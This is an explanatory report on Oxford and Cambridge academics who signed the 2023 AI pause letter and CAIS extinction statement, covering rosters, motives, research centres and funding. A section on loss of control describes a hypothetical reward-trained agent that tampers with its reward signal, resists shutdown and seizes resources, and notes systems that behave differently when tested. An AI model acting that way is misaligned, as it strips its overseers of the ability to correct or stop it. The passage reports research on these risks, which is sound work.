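# Oxford and Cambridge academics who signed the 2023 AI risk statements

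## What did the two statements say, and who at Oxford and Cambridge signed them?

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit think tank founded in 2014 to work on extreme risks from new technology, released "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), an open letter about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement about the risk that AI could cause human extinction (the CAIS statement). Computer scientists, company founders and professors in many countries signed one or both, including about three dozen academics at Oxford and Cambridge.

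Both universities already had research centres devoted to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some signatories worked in those centres, but many others were engineers, physicists, lawyers or economists with no obvious professional tie to the subject.

### The pause letter

The pause letter appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to a pause quickly.

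EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the opening, in which the institute warned of "profound risks to society and humanity" and of laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". It argued that nobody, including the people building them, could understand or reliably control the resulting systems. In the gentler closing lines, quoted in a forum post titled *FLI open letter*, the institute argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again and enjoy "a long AI summer".

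Nine days after publishing the letter, the Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would apply only to the few developers able to train such large models, while other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. Critics had objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" has no clear meaning. The institute replied that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. As a precedent, it cited the halt that biologists called on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, before the 1975 Asilomar conference wrote safety rules for the field. The letter also listed six other governance measures, including tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The institute admitted that these would take longer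 than six months.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign, so the Oxford and Cambridge signatories were endorsing wording they had not written.

### The CAIS statement

The CAIS statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It sets no deadline, proposes no policy, gives no probability of extinction, and doesn't explain how extinction would happen.

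The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. A longer text would have given potential signatories more to object to. In the introduction, the organisers wrote that experts can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to open up discussion and show people who took those risks seriously how many others did too.

Because of this difference, someone who thought extinction was a real possibility, but a six-month halt unworkable or badly timed, could sign the CAIS statement but not the pause letter. The clearest examples are the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all signed the CAIS statement. No one from OpenAI or Anthropic had signed the pause letter as of 29 March, according to *Oxford professors join Musk and Wozniak in call for six month pause*,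 a report in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell.

The pause letter could also appeal to people who worried mainly about propaganda, crime or the power of technology companies, and who might balk at a sentence about extinction. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, signed the letter but told Cherwell that she did not subscribe to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

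### The roster

The CAIS list is the better record. In October 2024 it included at least 18 people with Oxford affiliations and at least 8 with Cambridge affiliations. The Center sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and it put 10 of these 26 in the first group, seven at Oxford and three at Cambridge. The sorting is rough. For example, Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing, is in the second group.

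The evidence for the pause letter is patchier. Cherwell counted at least 13 members of Oxford's academic staff but named only two, Véliz and the machine-learning professor Michael Osborne. Most of the other names come from *List of Signatories in the Letter*, a blog's copy of the list with about 1,340 entries. Its size dates the copy to the letter's first days, since Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March and Cherwell later counted more than 30,000.

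| Name | University | Post as listed | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Oxford | Professor of Computer Science (also Carnegie Mellon) | Both |
| Jakob Foerster | Oxford | Associate Professor of Engineering Science | Both |
| Michael Osborne | Oxford | Professor of Machine Learning | Both |
| Atılım Güneş Baydin | Oxford | Lecturer in Machine Learning | Both |
| Philip Torr | Oxford | Professor of Engineering Science | CAIS statement |
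| Edith Elkind | Oxford | Professor of Computing Science | CAIS statement |
| Sara Khalid | Oxford | Professor | CAIS statement |
| Marina Jirotka | Oxford | Professor of Human Centred Computing | CAIS statement |
| Eva Vivalt | Oxford | Director, Global Priorities Institute (also Toronto) | CAIS statement |
| Hilary Greaves | Oxford | Professor of Philosophy | CAIS statement |
| William MacAskill | Oxford | Associate Professor | CAIS statement |
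| Toby Ord | Oxford | Senior Research Fellow | CAIS statement |
| Felix Reed-Tsochas | Oxford | Professor of Complex Systems | CAIS statement |
| Ian Shipsey | Oxford | Henry Moseley Professor of Physics | CAIS statement |
| Shivaji Sondhi | Oxford | Wykeham Professor of Physics | CAIS statement |
| Andrew Briggs | Oxford | Professor of Nanomaterials | CAIS statement |
| John Armour | Oxford | Professor of Law and Finance | CAIS statement |
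| Brian Christian | Oxford | Author (also UC Berkeley) | CAIS statement |
| Carissa Véliz | Oxford | Associate Professor, Philosophy and Institute for Ethics in AI | Pause letter |
| Anders Sandberg | Oxford | Senior Research Fellow, Future of Humanity Institute | Pause letter |
| Richard Compton | Oxford | Professor of Chemistry | Pause letter |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Assistant Professor of Computer Science | Both |
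| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge | Director, AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme | Both |
| Danit Gal | Cambridge | Associate Fellow, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Both |
| Martin Rees | Cambridge | Professor of Physics | CAIS statement |
| Samuel Albanie | Cambridge | Assistant Professor of Engineering | CAIS statement |
| Anil Madhavapeddy | Cambridge | Professor of Planetary Computing | CAIS statement |
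| Henning Grosse Ruse-Khan | Cambridge | Professor of Law | CAIS statement |
| Edoardo Gallo | Cambridge | Associate Professor of Economics | CAIS statement |
| Huw Price | Cambridge | Emeritus Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy | Pause letter; CAIS statement under a Bonn post |
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge | Senior Research Associate, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Pause letter |
| John Burden | Cambridge | Research Associate, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Pause letter |
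| Matthijs Maas | Cambridge | Senior Research Fellow, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (also Legal Priorities Project) | Pause letter |
| Christopher Markou | Cambridge | Lecturer and Leverhulme Early Career Fellow, Faculty of Law | Pause letter |
| Hirzi Luqman | Cambridge | Postdoctoral Fellow | Pause letter |

Seven people appear on both lists under an Oxford or Cambridge affiliation, four from Oxford and three from Cambridge. Price also signed both, but his CAIS entry lists only his emeritus chair at Bonn. Ó hÉigeartaigh's title also differs between the lists, and the pause letter has him as executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Seven Oxford names were found for the pause letter, so at least six of the thirteen that Cherwell reported remain unidentified.

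The university label fits some signatories only loosely. Conitzer and Vivalt held posts in North America at the same time, Gal was a technology adviser at the United Nations, and Christian's entry describes him first as author of *The Alignment Problem*, a book about AI safety. Others had ties too slight, or of the wrong kind, to count as Oxford or Cambridge academics. The pause letter's early signatories include an administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute, two visiting researchers at Cambridge centres, and José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who listed both Cambridge centres after his name. Students are a separate group, with at least four from Oxford and three from Cambridge in the early copy.

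Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute and did much to bring AI risk into academic debate, is notably missing from the several hundred names at the head of the CAIS list and from the early copy of the pause letter's signatures. He could have signed the pause letter later, as tens of thousands of people did. Cherwell noted that the letter cited his work.

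### How far to trust the lists

The two organisers handled signatures differently at first. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) checked each one through a confirmation email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It still requires anyone who signs through its online form to answer a verification email before it adds their name.

Somebody shared the Future of Life Institute's letter on social media before the embargo ended, and other people then added names to the list of signatories, some of them maliciously. The institute acknowledged this on 31 March, said that it had improved its process, and vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

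The blog's copy shows how rough the early list was. It includes Baydin and several other people twice. One entry attaches the biography of Timothy Wirth, a retired US senator, to a different person's name, and another lists a John Smith with no affiliation.

The evidence is therefore stronger for some of the pause-letter names in the table than for others. Cherwell interviewed both Osborne and Véliz as signatories. Another seven (Conitzer, Foerster, Baydin, Krueger, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Gal and Price) also signed the CAIS statement, where somebody did check signatures, so forged entries for them on the earlier list are unlikely though not impossible. For Sandberg, Compton, Avin, Burden, Maas and Luqman, the copy is the only evidence. Nothing about those six entries looks suspicious, and a signature from a specialist on AI risk such as Avin would be no surprise, but they are probable rather than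 certain. Markou's entry has some indirect support from a set of interviews at MIT.

### Why early signatories signed the pause letter

The interviews in Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) are the best evidence on what a pause-letter signature meant. The two MIT students asked early signatories for their reasons while the letter was still in the news. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people, including retired academics, law professors and chief executives. The interviewees read and approved the account of their own views.

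Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not like the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but signed because the big names on the list would get public attention. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

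The signatories shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast, but their aims depended on whom they hoped to reach. Some wanted to help developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious" when competition pushed them to hurry. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public. James Koppel, a software researcher, was willing to do a lot to persuade even one more person to take the risks seriously.

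Koppel was unusual in putting extinction first. He thought a 1 per cent chance that a technology would wipe out humanity was reason enough not to build it. Most of the others talked about nearer-term risks, such as misinformation, more convincing fraud, lost jobs, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a few companies. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe, but many accepted the underlying technical worry that developers cannot see why their models behave as they do. That makes it hard to check whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its designers or users intend.

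Only about a quarter of the people contacted contributed, MIT was over-represented by design, and those who replied may have been the ones with the most to explain, so the proportions are not a reliable guide to Oxford and Cambridge. Even so, the 37 contributions show that some well-qualified people signed without believing in the pause or expecting catastrophe. Signing the pause letter therefore does not, alone, establish that the signer held either view.

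None of the study's named interviewees held an Oxford post, though some respondents stayed anonymous. Its links to Cambridge are slight. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was also an associate fellow of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but he signed under his Bristol post. He wanted to push regulators to act, and he called the release of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering". Struckman and Kupiec also thank Markou, the Cambridge law lecturer, for his contribution. This suggests that his entry on the list is real, but they also thank at least one non-signatory and do not quote Markou by name.

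### What followed

No leading laboratory paused the training of larger systems for six months, and no government imposed the moratorium that the institute had proposed as a fallback.

In 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on limits that AI development and use must not cross. Its individual signatories include at least eight of the Oxford and Cambridge academics who signed in 2023. Conitzer, Foerster, Torr and Ord signed from Oxford, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Price from Cambridge. Elkind, by then at Northwestern University, and Krueger, by then at the University of Montreal, also signed. Five of the eight had signed both 2023 statements.

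Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, and Nicola Marzari, Cambridge's Cavendish Professor of Physics, were also among the initial signatories of the red lines call, though neither is on the 2023 list.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than the six-month pause requested in the earlier letter. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban, with no end date, on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and strong public support.

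## Which centres did the signatories come from, and what became of them?

Fourteen of the 35 people in the table worked in or had helped to found research centres that study existential risk or the effects of AI on society. They include half of those from Cambridge (7 of 14) and a third of those from Oxford (7 of 21).

The other 21 had no such post. Nine worked in computing, engineering or machine learning, four in physics, chemistry or materials, and three in law. Edoardo Gallo is an economist and Felix Reed-Tsochas studies complex systems. The entries for Sara Khalid, Hirzi Luqman and Brian Christian list no department.

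Oxford has since closed two of its centres, while Cambridge has grouped its own under a single institute.

| Centre | Signatories linked to it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | Sandberg, Ord | Closed April 2024 |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Oxford | Greaves, Vivalt, MacAskill | Closed July 2025 |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | Véliz, Conitzer | Open; director Edward Harcourt |
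| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Osborne and Ord, by 2026 | Open; co-directors Robert Trager and Osborne |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | Price, Rees, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Burden, Maas | Open; director S. M. Amadae |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), Cambridge | Price, Gal, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Open; academic director Stephen Cave |
| AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme (AI:FAR), Cambridge | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Open; director Ó hÉigeartaigh |

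### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg and Ord both worked there. In the history it published on closing, FHI said it had brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on big-picture questions about civilisation, and tried to shield them from ordinary academic pressures. Its researchers were writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before 2023. In 2012, for example, Sandberg, Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong published a paper on how to control an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions.

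According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its final report, Sandberg wrote that the last years were "affected by a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", a remark quoted in the Oxford Times. Bostrom also complained of a "pressure to conform", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*.

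In its statement, the university called the closure a difficult decision and credited FHI with an important contribution to the study of humanity's future, but said little about the reasons. Sandberg partly blamed FHI, which had grown too big for its place in the university without building the relationships a larger institute needed.

The freeze began about three years before either AI statement, so the signatures cannot explain it. The criticism of Bostrom over a racist email from the 1990s also came too late to explain it, since Cherwell described that criticism as recent in April 2023. The criticism came before the decision on contracts, but FHI does not mention it in its account.

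Some of the work continued elsewhere. The Decoder noted that the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of FHI, became independent. Sandberg now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and is also research lead of Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, an Oxford programme that holds small discussions and offers briefings to decision makers. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi, another signatory, directs the programme, and its affiliates include Ord and Bostrom. It listed 14 discussions between February and October 2026, on subjects including the economics of AI, biological design and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The programme names only Sondhi and Sandberg as key personnel, so it is much smaller than a research institute.

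### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how people can do the most good from an impartial point of view. Hilary Greaves was the founding director. Eva Vivalt, an economist, later took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. William MacAskill also worked there.

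The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied AI risk among many other subjects. Its listed publications include work on AI takeover and on the "shutdown problem", the difficulty of designing a capable AI agent that will let people switch it off. Others cover population ethics, animal welfare and charitable giving. GPI gave no reason for the closure on its closing page, but said that researchers elsewhere would continue many parts of its work. One of them is Lucius Caviola, a psychologist who studied attitudes to human extinction and to AI at GPI and is now an assistant professor at CFI in Cambridge.

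### The Oxford centres still open

The Institute for Ethics in AI was set up with part of a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone. It belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, which also housed FHI, but it had different concerns from the start. The faculty's announcement, *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI*, listed face recognition, voter profiling, weaponised drones and the future of employment among the problems the institute would tackle. Carissa Véliz was in the first team of seven, along with Carina Prunkl, a researcher from FHI.

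Edward Harcourt, a philosopher, took over as interim director for a 12-month term, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*. In August 2026 the institute's *Institute team* page listed 16 academic and research staff and eight graduate scholars. It still listed Véliz but not Vincent Conitzer, who had worked with the institute alongside his post in computer science. Most of the staff study topics such as privacy, regulation, trust and human agency, so extinction is at most a minor subject at the institute.

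The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is now the closest thing Oxford has to a centre for severe AI risk. According to its *About* page, it aims to "anticipate and mitigate lasting risks from AI" and combines technical work with policy. Its co-directors are Maike Osborne, who signed both statements as Michael Osborne, and Robert Trager, a specialist in international relations. Trager signed in 2023 from the University of California, Los Angeles, so he does not count as an Oxford signatory. He is now also a senior research fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and leads work on international governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to the Initiative's *Robert Trager* profile.

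In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had at least ten staff, including Ord as a senior researcher, and a larger number of affiliates. Fazl Barez leads its technical work on governance. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Some affiliates hold senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's promotional account, *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*.

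### The Cambridge centres

The philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, founded CSER in 2012 to study technological threats that could cause human extinction. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, CSER's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had previously managed research programmes at Oxford, including a collaboration between FHI and an insurer on systemic risk.

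Ó hÉigeartaigh was also CSER's acting director from 2021 to 2023, according to *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP). The pause letter therefore had the support of the centre's head and three of its researchers, Shahar Avin, John Burden and Matthijs Maas. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* publicised interviews about the letter with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Burden. This makes the unconfirmed entries for Avin and Burden on the early signature list more credible, though the page identifies only Ó hÉigeartaigh as a signatory.

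CSER has always studied other risks besides AI. Its work in 2022 included widely covered papers on catastrophic climate change and huge volcanic eruptions. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, became director in July 2023, and S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, followed in March 2025. Amadae studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* profile. Before becoming director, she had written with Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons.

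CFI has a wider brief, covering both the opportunities and the dangers of AI in the short and long term. It began in 2015–16 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, and with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley, according to CSaP. Price was an early academic director, and Danit Gal was an associate fellow when she signed.

AI:FAR is a joint programme of CSER and CFI. According to AI: Futures and Responsibility, the programme studies how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, looks for ways to reduce the risks, and works with governments and companies to put those methods into practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh directs it and is now an associate director of CFI.

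In late 2023 Cambridge brought CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI together as the Institute for Technology and Humanity (Electronic Specifier, *Cambridge University's new Institute for Technology and Humanity*). The centres kept their names and directors. Stephen Cave, academic director of CFI, and Anna Korhonen, director of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, jointly lead the institute. Rachel Adams is CFI's executive director.

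The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people in May 2026. Of the 27 under *Academic staff*, 20 belonged to CFI, five to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and only two, Amadae and Avin, to CSER. In January 2025 CSER had listed at least eight research associates, and Avin is the only one of them on the 2026 list.

CSER may not have shrunk as much as that suggests, because the academic list leaves out at least two researchers who appear in the full directory, and may leave out others. But Burden and three of the eight research associates are missing from the full directory too. It seems likely that CSER has lost a good part of its research staff, and that CFI now has most of Cambridge's specialists on AI and society. Many of CFI's staff work on other questions, such as design, education and ethics, so its 20 academics don't all study extinction.

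### Money from donors concerned about existential risk

Donors who already worried about existential risk paid for part of this work. The largest documented sums are:

- **GPI:** Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for running costs, as part of its work on global catastrophic risks.
- **FHI:** Elon Musk gave £1 million in 2015, through another organisation, for research on the threat from AI, according to GHLL's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024), a repost of a Guardian article.
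- **CSER:** the Future of Life Institute gave $1 million, which paid for a five-year director's post, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).
- **AI:FAR:** Tallinn gave $280,000 in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*, a database entry.

The CSER grant matters most for the signatures because its funder, the Future of Life Institute, also published the pause letter. The institute's support reached CSER over the year before July 2023, around the time four CSER staff signed. Tallinn co-founded both organisations. None of this shows that anyone signed to please a donor. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on the long-term effects of AI since 2011, and the salary mentioned on the grant page is the next director's, not a signatory's. Still, outsiders cannot treat those four signatures as wholly independent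 of the organisation that asked for them.

Donors can also influence a field by paying for posts that attract people who already think the subject important, without pressing anyone to change a conclusion. GPI's publications are some evidence of how far that went. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", GPI researcher David Thorstad attacked the idea that self-improving AI would rapidly become far more intelligent than people. In another paper, he challenged the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. GPI therefore supported work that undercut the case for its donors' priorities, although existential risk still took up a large share of its agenda. Thorstad was a visiting fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI in 2026.

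This concern applies differently to the Leverhulme Trust and Schwarzman, whose gifts supported AI research more broadly. It is weakest for the 21 signatories outside the centres, whose university posts did not depend on public concern about extinction.

### Other signatories who moved

Several of those 21 have also left. David Krueger and Edith Elkind had moved to North American universities by 2025, and Samuel Albanie, the Cambridge engineer, was working at Google DeepMind by then. MacAskill had joined Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, before GPI closed. Ian Shipsey, the particle physicist who headed Oxford's physics department, died in October 2024.

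## What have the Oxford signatories said about AI risk, and who at Oxford disagrees?

The pause letter cited a 2022 paper by one of its Oxford signatories, Maike Osborne (listed in 2023 as Michael Osborne). She wrote it with Michael Cohen, then her doctoral student, and Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI system trained by reward would probably seize control of that reward, and that people might not survive this.

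### Loss of control

People would lose control of AI if they could no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. The 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* describes one way this could happen. It is about reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring more of it. Developers hope that if they reward only good results, an agent that maximises reward will produce good results.

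In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), Cohen and Hutter used a simple example to show how this could fail. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box makes the problem easier, since real developers have no perfect measure of what they want.

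The agent's reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both explanations fit everything the agent has observed. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4, the paper has 1 written on it, and the agent receives a reward of 1. The reward must then equal the number the camera sees. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

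Cohen went through the assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Together with the article, it gives six:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the explanation that its developers intended.
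4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. It is possible for an agent to gain enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

Cheating becomes dangerous because people might take the paper away or switch the agent off. Cohen imagines an agent with only a one-in-a-million chance of failing to get maximum reward for the next million years. If more defences would cut that to one in ten million, the agent will build them, because nothing in its design penalises effort. Even protection against asteroids is worth having, because one could hit the camera. The agent would eventually outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food, according to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

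Cohen does not think the assumptions always hold. For example, a chess program would probably never model its reward as coming from anything except winning, because any other explanation would have to include a much more complicated account of computers on Earth. He has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the argument requires. In the article, he and Hutter asked other researchers to look for designs that break the assumptions, and suggested that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to make long-term plans in environments that include people.

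Developers may not solve the problem by pressing a button to tell the agent that a reading from the sheet of paper doesn't count. The agent could wrongly conclude that its reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Another option is to restrict what the system can do. In their 2012 paper, Sandberg, Armstrong and Bostrom concluded that a question-answering "oracle" might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but could still be dangerous.

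The interviewer Fin Moorhouse asked why an agent clever enough to stop a comet would not just edit its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that an agent that did only this would expect people to shut it down the next day, so it would need to take control as well.

Another dispute is whether training by reward produces a system that seeks reward or one with a set of habits that happened to earn reward in training. Cohen accepts that habits may be enough for narrow tasks, but thinks that an agent able to act generally in the world must work out what earns reward as it goes along. His case is strongest for agents of that kind. It applied less directly to GPT-4, since language models learn mostly by predicting text and are trained with reward at a later stage.

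### Osborne's evidence to Parliament and later work

Osborne and Cohen took these worries to Parliament two months before the pause letter. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) lists them as the first witnesses on 25 January.

Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI "could kill everyone", according to The Independent. He compared an agent trained by reward to a dog that finds the treat cupboard and no longer needs to please its owner. Osborne called the bleak scenario "realistic", according to Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament*. Computer Weekly reported that Osborne also warned of an arms race in which technology companies drop safeguards to keep up with competitors.

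When signing the CAIS statement that May, Osborne compared AI to an invasive species, saying in *Hundreds of tech leaders call for world to treat AI as danger* (2023) that people do not understand AI very well, so it might become a new competitor that threatens human survival. In the University of Oxford profile *Meeting the needs of society with AI*, Osborne also worries about biased decisions by public authorities, falling pay, criminals who clone voices, and AI that helps somebody design a lethal virus.

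Osborne's more recent concern is how little anyone reliably knows about AI systems, and her call with Barez for better measurement tools reflects this. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Maike Osborne*, she calls AI "a real existential threat". She writes that capable observers disagree about what current systems can do, and that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. Governments and companies make important decisions using single scores on fixed tests, with no indication of how uncertain the scores are or when they go out of date.

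Osborne proposes Bayesian inference as a remedy, a mathematical method for updating a belief as evidence arrives. An evaluator would start with an estimate of a system's abilities, choose the most informative test for its cost, and revise the estimate and its margin of uncertainty. The evaluator would also say when the conclusion expires, because developers keep changing their systems.

Two problems make this hard. A system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, and Osborne asks whether test results can reveal its ordinary behaviour even in principle. AI may also speed up AI research, so that its abilities grow faster than people can oversee them. Many companies promise to add safeguards once a model develops a dangerous ability, but Osborne points out that keeping this promise depends on how well monitoring detects the ability.

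### The philosophers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He regarded AI as the largest single risk and put the total from all existential risks at 1 in 6. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates are considered judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. In a 2024 lecture, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed changes since the book, including the shift from game-playing agents to language models and the race between companies.

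William MacAskill now worries about the speed of technological change as much as alignment. He and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. Societies would then have to make many decisions quickly, some of them hard to reverse. The challenges the paper describes include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that use AI to stay in power, and digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. Solving alignment would not settle any of these, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be a mistake to leave them all to future AI systems.

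Hilary Greaves has written less about AI in particular. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), she and MacAskill treated work on AI safety as one way people today might improve the very long-run future. Their argument depends heavily on how many people could live in that future, while Cohen's does not, because the agent he describes would be a disaster for people alive at the time.

### Misuse and concentrated power

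Philip Torr, an engineering professor who signed the CAIS statement, has emphasised how people might use AI. He thinks the benefits will outweigh the harms "if we tread carefully", but that one of the biggest immediate risks is that governments and companies will be able to process enough data to control society. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, he warned of "some Orwellian future" under a totalitarian state.

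Torr made the remark in May 2024 to accompany "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in Science by 25 researchers. Torr co-wrote it with two other signatories from the 2023 lists, Atılım Güneş Baydin of Oxford and David Krueger, then at Cambridge. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman were also co-authors.

The paper is much more specific than the CAIS statement. It warns that AI could outperform people in many critical areas within this decade or the next, and that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. The co-authors wanted governments to set up expert oversight bodies with far more money than existing ones. The US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year at the time, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

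They also wanted companies to make a "safety case" for their systems, as aviation firms do, so that developers have to show a system is safe before regulators accept it. Stricter rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain abilities, and would relax if progress slowed. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit the systems' autonomy, and halt work until adequate protections exist. The power to halt work resembles the pause letter's demand, but it depends on what a system can do and has no fixed six-month term.

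Carissa Véliz, who rejects longtermism, signed the pause letter for a different reason. She objects that private companies develop most AI and lobby hard against control. She told Cherwell that society would have a much better chance of a good outcome if it spent even a fraction of the money going into AI on researching how to govern it ethically.

In October 2023, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Véliz complained that politicians had ignored years of warnings from serious researchers, many of them women. She said the politicians became interested only when "powerful men with ties to big tech" began to talk about risk. She also said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that executives have conflicts of interest and should not dominate the discussion. Osborne agreed on this point and wanted democracies, rather than "a small number of opaque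 tech firms", to govern AI.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that, because people often disagree about how an AI system should behave, developers should combine their views using social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions. Marina Jirotka, also a computer scientist, and Alan Winfield proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out why an accident happened. Neither proposal depends on a belief that AI could cause extinction.

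Shivaji Sondhi, Sara Khalid and John Armour do not appear to have explained their signatures publicly.

### Hype and present harms

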